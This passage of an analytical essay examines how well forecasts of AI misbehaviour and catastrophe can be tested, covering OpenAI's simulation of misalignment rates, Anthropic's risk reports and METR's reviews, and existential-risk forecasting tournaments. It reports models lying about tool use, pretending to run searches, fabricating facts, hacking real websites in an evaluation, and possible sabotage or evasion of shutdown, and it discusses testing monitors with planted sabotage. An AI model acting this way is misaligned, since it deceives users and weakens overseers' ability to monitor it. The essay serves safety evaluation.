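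The average depends heavily on a few common misbehaviours, so the 0.6567 doesn't show that the simulation is useless. For fabricated facts, the simulation forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies, while the previous model had 268 and GPT-5.4 had 322. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average. For lying about tools, it correctly forecast a large rise, from 65 to 198, and the observed rate was 207.

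The third hypothesis held, since an audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. By the rule of three, the upper limit for something never seen in 700,000 replies would be about 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues' threshold, 0.00286%, is seven times higher because they assumed the audit might overlook anything with fewer than ten cases and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. At that rate, a misbehaviour would appear 20 times on average and have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

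That limit also assumes that the audit never misses a new kind of misbehaviour with ten or more cases. The only evidence for this is a retrospective simulation in which the audit found "calculator hacking", where GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an audit that finds only 5% of new misbehaviours, and calculator hacking was unusually common.

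OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

### Twelve of thirteen against seven of thirteen

A simpler question is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI reports that, among categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%. The paper's full list of results shows that these percentages represent 12 and 7 of 13 cases, spread over three releases.

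If the 13 cases were independent, the exact 95% intervals would be 64% to 99.8% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for the challenging prompts. The intervals overlap, but both methods faced the same cases, so a better test is to compare the methods on the cases where only one was right. There were five, and the simulation was right in all of them. If the two methods were equally likely to be right in each of these cases, one of them would be right in all five 6.25% of the time.

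Three of those five cases concern extremism. The challenging prompts produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues count as a tie and therefore a miss. That rule is reasonable for a developer who needs a prediction, but these misses reflect the small size of the old test more than the quality of its prompts. Without the ties, the simulation leads by two cases to none. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would lead by that much half the time.

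A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the challenging prompts did so in 16. Only the simulation was right in six cases, and only the challenging prompts were right in two. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. The simulation probably predicts direction better, but there are too few cases to show it.

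### Sixty pairs from three releases

The 60 forecasts of rates look like a larger sample. Forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is high mostly because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous model's rates. The simulation was within a factor of two in 15 of 20 categories, compared with 13 for the previous model's rates.

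The 60 errors also share causes. All 20 forecasts for one release come from the same sample of conversations, the same simulated tools and the same grader, so a flaw in any of these can shift many forecasts at once. Williams and colleagues suspect a fixed bias in their simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated harmful content in eight of the eleven categories and overestimated it in two.

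If errors within a release have a correlation of 0.2 and releases are unrelated, the 60 pairs provide as much information as 12.5 independent outcomes. If the same flaws carry over between releases, so that all 60 errors have that correlation, the equivalent is 4.7. The most cautious approach is to count each release as one outcome. Among the 13 large changes, the simulation predicted more directions correctly than the challenging prompts did in all three releases, which would happen by luck one time in eight.

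### When there is too much data

For any one category, by contrast, there can be enough data to detect errors too small to matter. With 700,000 independent replies, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect an error of only 7% in a forecast of 250 cases per 100,000, and no developer would delay a release because the rate was 268 instead of 250. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the test can detect an error of about 35%.

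The next table tests six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts in two ways. The first test checks whether the true rate could be exactly the forecast, and the second checks whether it is within a factor of two of the forecast, using a one-sided 5% test at each limit. Rates are per 100,000 replies. The verdicts are approximate because they assume 700,000 independent replies and treat each forecast as an exact number.

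| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Observed | Exactly as forecast? | Within a factor of two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | not rejected | shown |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | rejected | shown |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | rejected | shown |
| Reinforcing delusions and similar beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | rejected | undecided |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | rejected | rejected |
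| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | rejected | rejected |

Across all 20 categories, the first test rejects 15 forecasts. The second rejects five, shows that 12 are within a factor of two, and leaves three undecided. The second test is much more useful because it separates forecasts that would mislead a developer from those that are slightly off. But a factor of two won't suit every category. For sexual content involving minors, even a 50% rise might matter.

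The first test is strict partly because it ignores the forecasts' own sampling error. If each forecast is based on about 200,000 simulated replies, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, accounting for that error reduces the number of rejections from 15 to nine.

The replies aren't independent either. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. A forecast could be right over a model's whole life and still fail a strict test on the two weeks the team happened to measure.

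The forecast for calculator hacking was too low even with such an allowance. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, or about 12 in 700,000, but there were about 246. If the forecast were right, the chance of seeing that many would be less than one in 10²⁰⁰. Even twice the forecast rate would give only about 24 cases. An error this large could have been detected with about 8,500 independent replies. With that many, a one-sided 5% test would have had 80% power to show that the true rate was more than double the forecast, and two cases would have been enough for a significant result.

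The rate tripled from the previous model's 11 per 100,000, although the forecast implied that the problem would nearly disappear.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so changes in what users ask could not affect the result. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team has since replaced the part of the system it suspects. In a separate trial with coding agents, better simulated tools made it almost impossible for another model to tell simulated work from real work. The diagnosis is convincing, but the repair won't get a real test until the next release.

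### A rate without a range

Williams and colleagues use "rate calibration" to mean how close forecast rates are to observed rates, which differs slightly from the calibration of stated probabilities. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 can be read as a probability of 0.0017% for each reply, and in that sense it was testable and failed. But OpenAI didn't give a range to show how confident it was in the rate. The observed rate would have been well outside a 90% range of 1 to 3 per 100,000, but inside one of 0.1 to 50. Without a range, there is no stated confidence to compare with how often OpenAI's forecasts come close.

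Forecasters could base their ranges on past errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applied the same kind of simulation to WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found that 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. Someone using WildChat to forecast the next model could therefore publish 95% ranges from one-eleventh of each predicted rate to 11 times that rate. If the real rates for four or more of 20 independent categories fell outside their ranges, a one-sided test at the 5% level would show overconfidence.

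Such ranges would be very wide. For a forecast of 10 per 100,000, the range would run from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The ranges would also be too narrow for some categories and too wide for others, because Sheahan and Carroll's errors were much larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks. Since one flaw can cause errors in many categories at once, it would take several releases to find out whether the ranges were calibrated.

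### Forecasting behaviour that tests never show

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it. They measure this chance for each request in the test, then estimate the highest chance among many more requests.

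The method puts each probability *p* on the scale −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme-value theory suggests that on this scale, the highest value among *n* requests rises by about the same amount each time *n* grows tenfold. The forecaster fits a straight line to the ten highest values in the test and extends it.

For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about one in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 requests, and one in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests could easily produce no harmful answers, even though wider use would soon produce some.

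Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the values. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so this one tends to overestimate, which is the better kind of error for a safety test.

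The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten often missed by far more. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that came within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 2,000.

These are also point forecasts, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. If they had claimed 90% confidence that each forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value, and the true hit rate was 72%, detecting the overconfidence would take about 29 independent forecasts, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. If the true hit rate was 86%, it would take about 480.

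The "deployment" in these experiments was also another sample of machine-written requests from the same source. Real users send billions of requests and change their behaviour when a new model appears. The results therefore show that the extrapolation often works when only the number of requests changes, but its accuracy after a real release is unknown.

### From "very low" to "low"

The forecasts that matter most for safety don't include numerical probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by the company's models as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research as "very low", but gave no probability for either. On automated research, it said the company did "not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

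In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's (2026) system card for the next models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, rated the alignment risk as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the main text. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" in June. By August, it had raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

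In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) goes through the August argument claim by claim. It breaks the risk down into the probability that a model is misaligned in some way, the harm this would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. These can't be multiplied because the ratings thezvi quotes are all words, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The argument by itself supports a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain.

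That adjustment was reasonable, because even a small chance that a safety argument is wrong can account for most of the risk. Suppose a company is 90% sure that its argument is sound, and puts the risk at 0.1% if it is and 5% if it isn't. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%, and most of that comes from the second term. But a reader can't tell from the words alone whether the change from "very low" to "low" meant that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

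Such a rating is hard to contradict. Suppose "very low" means at most a 1% chance of catastrophe in the period each report covers. Anthropic planned a report every three to six months, so showing at the 5% level that the risk is below 1% would take 75 to 150 years without a catastrophe, even if the risk stayed constant and the periods were independent. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the rating, but the company could say that "very low" had meant 5%.

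Much of this harm might never be visible as an event. Anthropic's February report is mostly about sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by half. Successful sabotage would then raise a 2% chance of catastrophe to 3%, and no record of outcomes could reveal the difference.

### What an outside reviewer can check

Outside reviewers can still check whether the evidence supports the rating. Anthropic's February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, agrees with the "very low" rating but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated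 any potentially dangerous field of research.

For its main evidence, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so the results would look the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 0.1% or 49%. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%. All 16 answers were also forecasts of the same outcome, so even if that outcome were known, it would be little evidence of the employees' calibration.

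Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the employees, but asking only those who gave worrying answers to reconsider can only make the result more reassuring.

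The February report contained a numerical threshold for the same question. On an internal set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 was supposed to show that the model did not match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, and the conclusion stayed the same. The threshold may have been poor, and crossing it didn't prove that the model could do the job. But a threshold is a test only if crossing it changes the conclusion, or if the company says beforehand what other evidence would override it.

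In a separate review of Anthropic's case on sabotage, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause a visible incident in that time. If the chance was 20%, seeing no incident reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by only a fifth.

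These reviews had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review on automated research, though it removed nothing. According to thezvi, the trust that can order an outside review of the August report had not ordered one.

Some premises behind the ratings are much easier to test than the ratings themselves. Anthropic's argument relies on the company noticing misbehaviour before it does serious harm. Thezvi points out that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only in a later review. This is direct evidence against the premise, although it comes from a test environment and not from the monitoring of everyday work.

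According to the February report, Anthropic had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end. It could do so by planting sabotage attempts. If the monitors caught 29 independent attempts in a row, this would show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of attempts like those. Real sabotage by a capable model trying to avoid notice might be harder to catch, so the result would apply to it only to the extent that the planted attempts resemble it.

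## Estimates of AI catastrophe: what can be tested before they resolve

AI companies rate the risk of catastrophe in words, but several groups of forecasters have estimated its probability. The best-known figures come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants estimated the chance that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2100. According to a summary by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts.

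*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports the results of an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Institute ran it in spring 2023. The main question was "By 2100, will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. After eight weeks, the median forecast was 0.12% among 11 skeptics and 20% among 11 people concerned about AI.

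The organisers picked skeptics who had given a risk below 1% in the tournament and concerned participants whom they expected to say more than 10%, so the wider gap in 2023 doesn't mean that opinions had moved apart.

The later *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts interviewed in 2022 and 2023 gave an average chance of 17% that the human population would fall below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. These experts were also highly concerned about AI. Older estimates that Hadshar collects, with various definitions and dates, range from 0.0005% to 10%.

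### What survival would prove

If no catastrophe happens, the Bayes factor in favour of the lower of two estimates is

$$\frac{1-p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}.$$

Superforecasters put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%, so the ratio of the probabilities they gave to survival is 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should, after seeing humanity survive to 2100, put 50.7% of their trust in the superforecasters. For forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, the ratio is 1.25, which would raise trust in the lower forecast from 50% to 55.5%.

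| Event caused by AI | Lower and higher estimate | Factor for the lower if it doesn't happen | Factor for the higher if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001%, 0.02% | 1.0002 | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03%, 1.1% | 1.01 | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38%, 3% | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12%, 20% | 1.25 | 167 |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13%, 12% | 1.11 | 5.6 |

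One century without a catastrophe also can't show that a forecaster overstated the risk. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, rejecting a 3% forecast of extinction as too high would take 99 independent runs of the century without an extinction, and rejecting a 20% forecast of catastrophe would take 14 without a catastrophe. If the true risks were 0.38% and 0.12% respectively, these tests would have 69% and 98% power. Rejecting the superforecasters' 0.38% as too high would take 787 event-free runs.

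The question in the last row of the table is more useful because people would still be alive to score it. If AI did cause deaths on that scale, a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the superforecasters' 2.13% as too low, but not the experts' 12%.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Nobody would be left to check a forecast after an extinction, so every record people can read will show no extinctions, no matter how high the risk was. With enough histories, a tester could show that a forecaster overstates the risk, but survivors could not show that a forecaster understates it, however many histories they had.

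This also spoils the usual way of rewarding honest forecasts. Suppose the true risk is *q*, the forecaster says *p*, and the organisers apply the Brier score only if people survive. The forecaster's expected penalty is then

$$(1-q)\,p^2,$$

which is smallest at *p* = 0, whatever *q* is. If the organisers could also score the forecast after an extinction, the penalty would gain a second term, $q(1-p)^2$, and the best answer would be *p* = *q*.

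A collapse without extinction would leave survivors, but under the collaboration's definition they would have to wait a million years to confirm it.

### Short-run accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Trusting the participants who have been most accurate so far therefore does not clearly favor higher or lower estimates.

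How much this rules out depends on the sample. With *n* independent participants, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a correlation of about

$$r = \tanh\!\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

If all 169 participants were included, the smallest true correlation the test could reliably detect is 0.21. It is 0.26 for the 117 superforecasters and AI experts who answered the extinction question, and 0.50 for the 29 experts alone. Even with all 169, a true correlation of 0.1 would have reached significance only about a quarter of the time. Participants also worked in teams and shared arguments, so their answers provided less information than those of 169 independent people.

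A measured correlation of exactly zero among 169 independent people would rule out correlations stronger than about 0.15 in either direction. But that limit applies to the correlation with measured accuracy, which is a noisy measure of skill when it is based on 38 related questions. If skill explains only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores, the measured correlation is half the correlation with skill, and the tournament could reliably detect a correlation with skill only if it were at least about 0.43.

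Even a strong correlation would have to be extrapolated a long way. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence about forecasting skill covers questions up to two years ahead. In one large comparison that included superforecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. Skill at such questions might carry over to questions about 2100, but nobody has measured whether it does.

### What the two sides expect to learn by 2030

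*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument in the tournament didn't materially move either side. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration therefore asked participants which events would change their minds before the forecasts resolved. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate would be if it didn't.

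The table gives each group's median answers for seven of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not be exactly consistent with one another.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Their risk if yes, if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Their risk if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25%, 22.8% | 1% | 1%, 0.10% |
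| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6%, 32.4% | 3% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28%, 16.7% | 5% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40%, 18.9% | 2% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2%, 23.8% | 5% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
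| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25%, 25% | 20% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20%, 23.8% | 20% | 0.12%, 0.10% |

Rosenberg and colleagues score each question by how much a person expects to learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn by finding out whether the catastrophe happens. The best question for the concerned group, about the five researchers, scored 2.43%, and the best for the skeptics, about superforecasters, scored 1.15%. Both questions are about whether people like those in the group will change their minds, which is evidence about AI only if those people have found evidence about AI themselves.

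Six questions had no informational value for the median person on either side. They included whether American economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require tests before AI systems are deployed. Mathematics, where AI has since surprised forecasters most, had little informational value for the concerned group and none for the median skeptic.

The question about evaluators did most to reduce disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic at 0.20% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A "yes" would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would raise their estimate a lot and the skeptic only slightly. A "no" would narrow it to 19.2. They put the expected gap at 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. (Weighting the two gaps directly by their stated 22% chance of a "yes" gives about 21.7.) Most of the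 expected reduction comes from the concerned participant lowering their estimate after a "no".

To find better questions, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people and wrote 75 questions from their answers. The best one, about whether AI will have caused large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response, averaged 6.34% on the same percentage scale. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Only eight forecasters rated most of the questions, so the exact scores are uncertain.

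These questions can still test the groups' near-term calibration. The collaboration had 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each. A forecaster who gave the concerned group's median answers would expect 8.3 of the questions to resolve "yes", and one who gave the skeptics' would expect 3.6. If the questions were independent, seven or more "yes" resolutions would be enough to reject the skeptics' figures as too low in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and four or fewer would be enough to reject the concerned group's as too high. Each test would have between 70% and 80% power if the other group's figures were right.

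The questions are not independent, since faster AI progress would raise the chance of many of the outcomes at once. With a correlation of 0.1 between all pairs, the 33 questions would provide about as much information as eight independent ones, and neither test would have much power.

A finding in 2030 that a forecaster is miscalibrated would also concern only the forecasts for 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much it should change anyone's trust in the estimates for 2100. It should have some effect, because a skeptic who gave AI evading shutdown a 1% chance, and then saw it happen, would have reason to doubt the model of AI behind the 0.12% estimate.

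### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The tournament had to reward long-run forecasts without waiting for outcomes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had discussed the problem of slow feedback in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), along with a remedy called reciprocal scoring. Forecasters give their own probability and predict what other forecasters will say, and the organisers score those predictions about others as soon as everyone has answered.

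The forecasters who did best on this score gave lower probabilities of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters, and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, compared with 3% for all experts. The top fifth of experts had only five members, so its median is one person's answer.

Predicting what others believe takes attention and an understanding of their arguments. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who are good at it also forecast better in the short run, but whether this holds over decades is unknown. The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting superforecasters' beliefs, but no better at predicting experts' beliefs. Hadshar suggests this may only show that superforecasters are a small community whose members talk to each other.

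Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that everyone shares. A participant who predicts that superforecasters will say 0.38% gets full marks whether the true risk is 0.001% or 30%. The method is therefore a reasonable way to encourage effort, but a poor reason to replace an estimate of 3% with one of 0.24%.

### Checks of logical consistency

A tester can find some mistakes before any outcome resolves, because the forecasts contradict each other. For example, a forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100 has made a mistake, because any extinction by 2050 also counts as extinction by 2100.

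Conditional forecasts allow a stricter check. If *C* is some earlier event, then

$$P(\text{extinction}) \ge P(C)\times P(\text{extinction} \mid C).$$

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise that estimate to 1%. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction by 2100, and 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. A single forecaster who gave both answers could put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at no more than 22.5%. If the same forecaster elsewhere puts it at 40%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

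The check works only when all the answers come from one person. In the collaboration, the skeptics' medians were a 20% chance that superforecasters will expect extinction-capable technology, and a 0.75% risk if they do. The product is 0.15%, which is higher than the group's overall estimate of 0.12%. But different people gave the median answer to each question, so every skeptic may have been consistent.

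The way a question is asked can matter far more than such slips. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that, in the tournament's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they asked for percentages. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, because most of the experts had already formed careful views on the topics and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, but had no measurement of it.

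This is a serious problem for the public's figures, although it doesn't show which format gave the better answer. Passing every check would show even less about accuracy, because forecasters can be perfectly consistent whether their estimate is 0.001% or 50%.

### Splitting the risk into steps

A forecaster can also break a catastrophe into events that must happen first, some of which will resolve while people are still around. Hadshar quotes an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for the years up to 2070:

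1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive anyway (40%).
4. Some of those in use do seek power, and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion (65%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is their product, about 14%. Carlsmith estimates a 5% chance of the final catastrophe, which implies about a 37% chance that damage on that scale leads to it.

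Splitting the estimate into steps makes it much easier to see where two people disagree, and some steps can be checked. But each step resolves only once, and one that depends on earlier steps may never resolve. Small errors also compound. If each of the four probabilities is ten points too high, the true product is 6.4%, less than half of Carlsmith's. Detecting a ten-point error in a forecaster who repeatedly gives probabilities near 60% takes about 200 independent outcomes, with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

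A forecaster could be calibrated on every testable step and still be wrong about the total risk. Carlsmith's first four steps would give a total risk of 0.14% if the final link had a probability of 1%, and 14% if it had a probability of 100%. Both forecasts assign the same probabilities to the first four steps, so the outcomes of those steps couldn't distinguish between them.

Calibration on individual events doesn't show that a forecaster can judge how likely those events are to occur together. If two events each have a 10% chance, the chance of both is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together, so a forecaster who gives each event the right probability could still be wrong by a factor of ten about the chance of both.

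In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics and the concerned nearly agreed on the chance that AI will outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the groups' forecasts imply risks after it arrives of about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned, which differ by a factor of 170. Finding out whether such AI arrives would therefore leave most of their disagreement untested.

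Researchers can replay a game many times to test conditional forecasts, which they can't do with real events. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, then compare the forecasts with the distribution of outcomes. This could expose a forecaster who handles conditional probabilities badly, as AI systems did when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. It can't show how a powerful AI would behave outside the game.

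### Whether to use a number that nobody can score

One response is to give these estimates very little weight. They differ by a factor of more than 100 among people who spent weeks studying each other's arguments, and one skeptic in the collaboration called long-term forecasts "very unreliable". *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* reports that even the collaboration's near-term questions didn't help its author improve a model of the world. It quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who argued that AI safety needs deep research into specific topics more than shallow guesses.

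The opposing argument is that people have to make decisions even when the estimates can't be tested. A government that ignores the risk because nobody can measure it is acting as if the risk were close to zero, which is also an untested estimate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger, which requires some estimate of the danger. It uses the tournament's forecasts while acknowledging that they may be wrong.

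Both arguments have merit, and how much they conflict depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and its downsides are as bad as a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. The measure is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1%, as it is in all four main estimates. If the downsides are ten times worse, the risk has to be above 1%. The experts and the concerned group would then adopt the measure, and the superforecasters and skeptics would reject it.

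In practice, the two sides often want similar things. Both superforecasters and experts in the tournament said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. One of the collaboration's skeptics considered both a 1% and a 25% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity far too high, and saw no reason for policy to differ between them.

When the choice depends on the size of the risk, distrusting the high estimates isn't enough to justify using the low one. Someone who gives the skeptics' 0.12% nine times as much weight as the concerned group's 20% should act on a risk of 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 20% estimate, and the total is high enough to justify adopting the more expensive measure.
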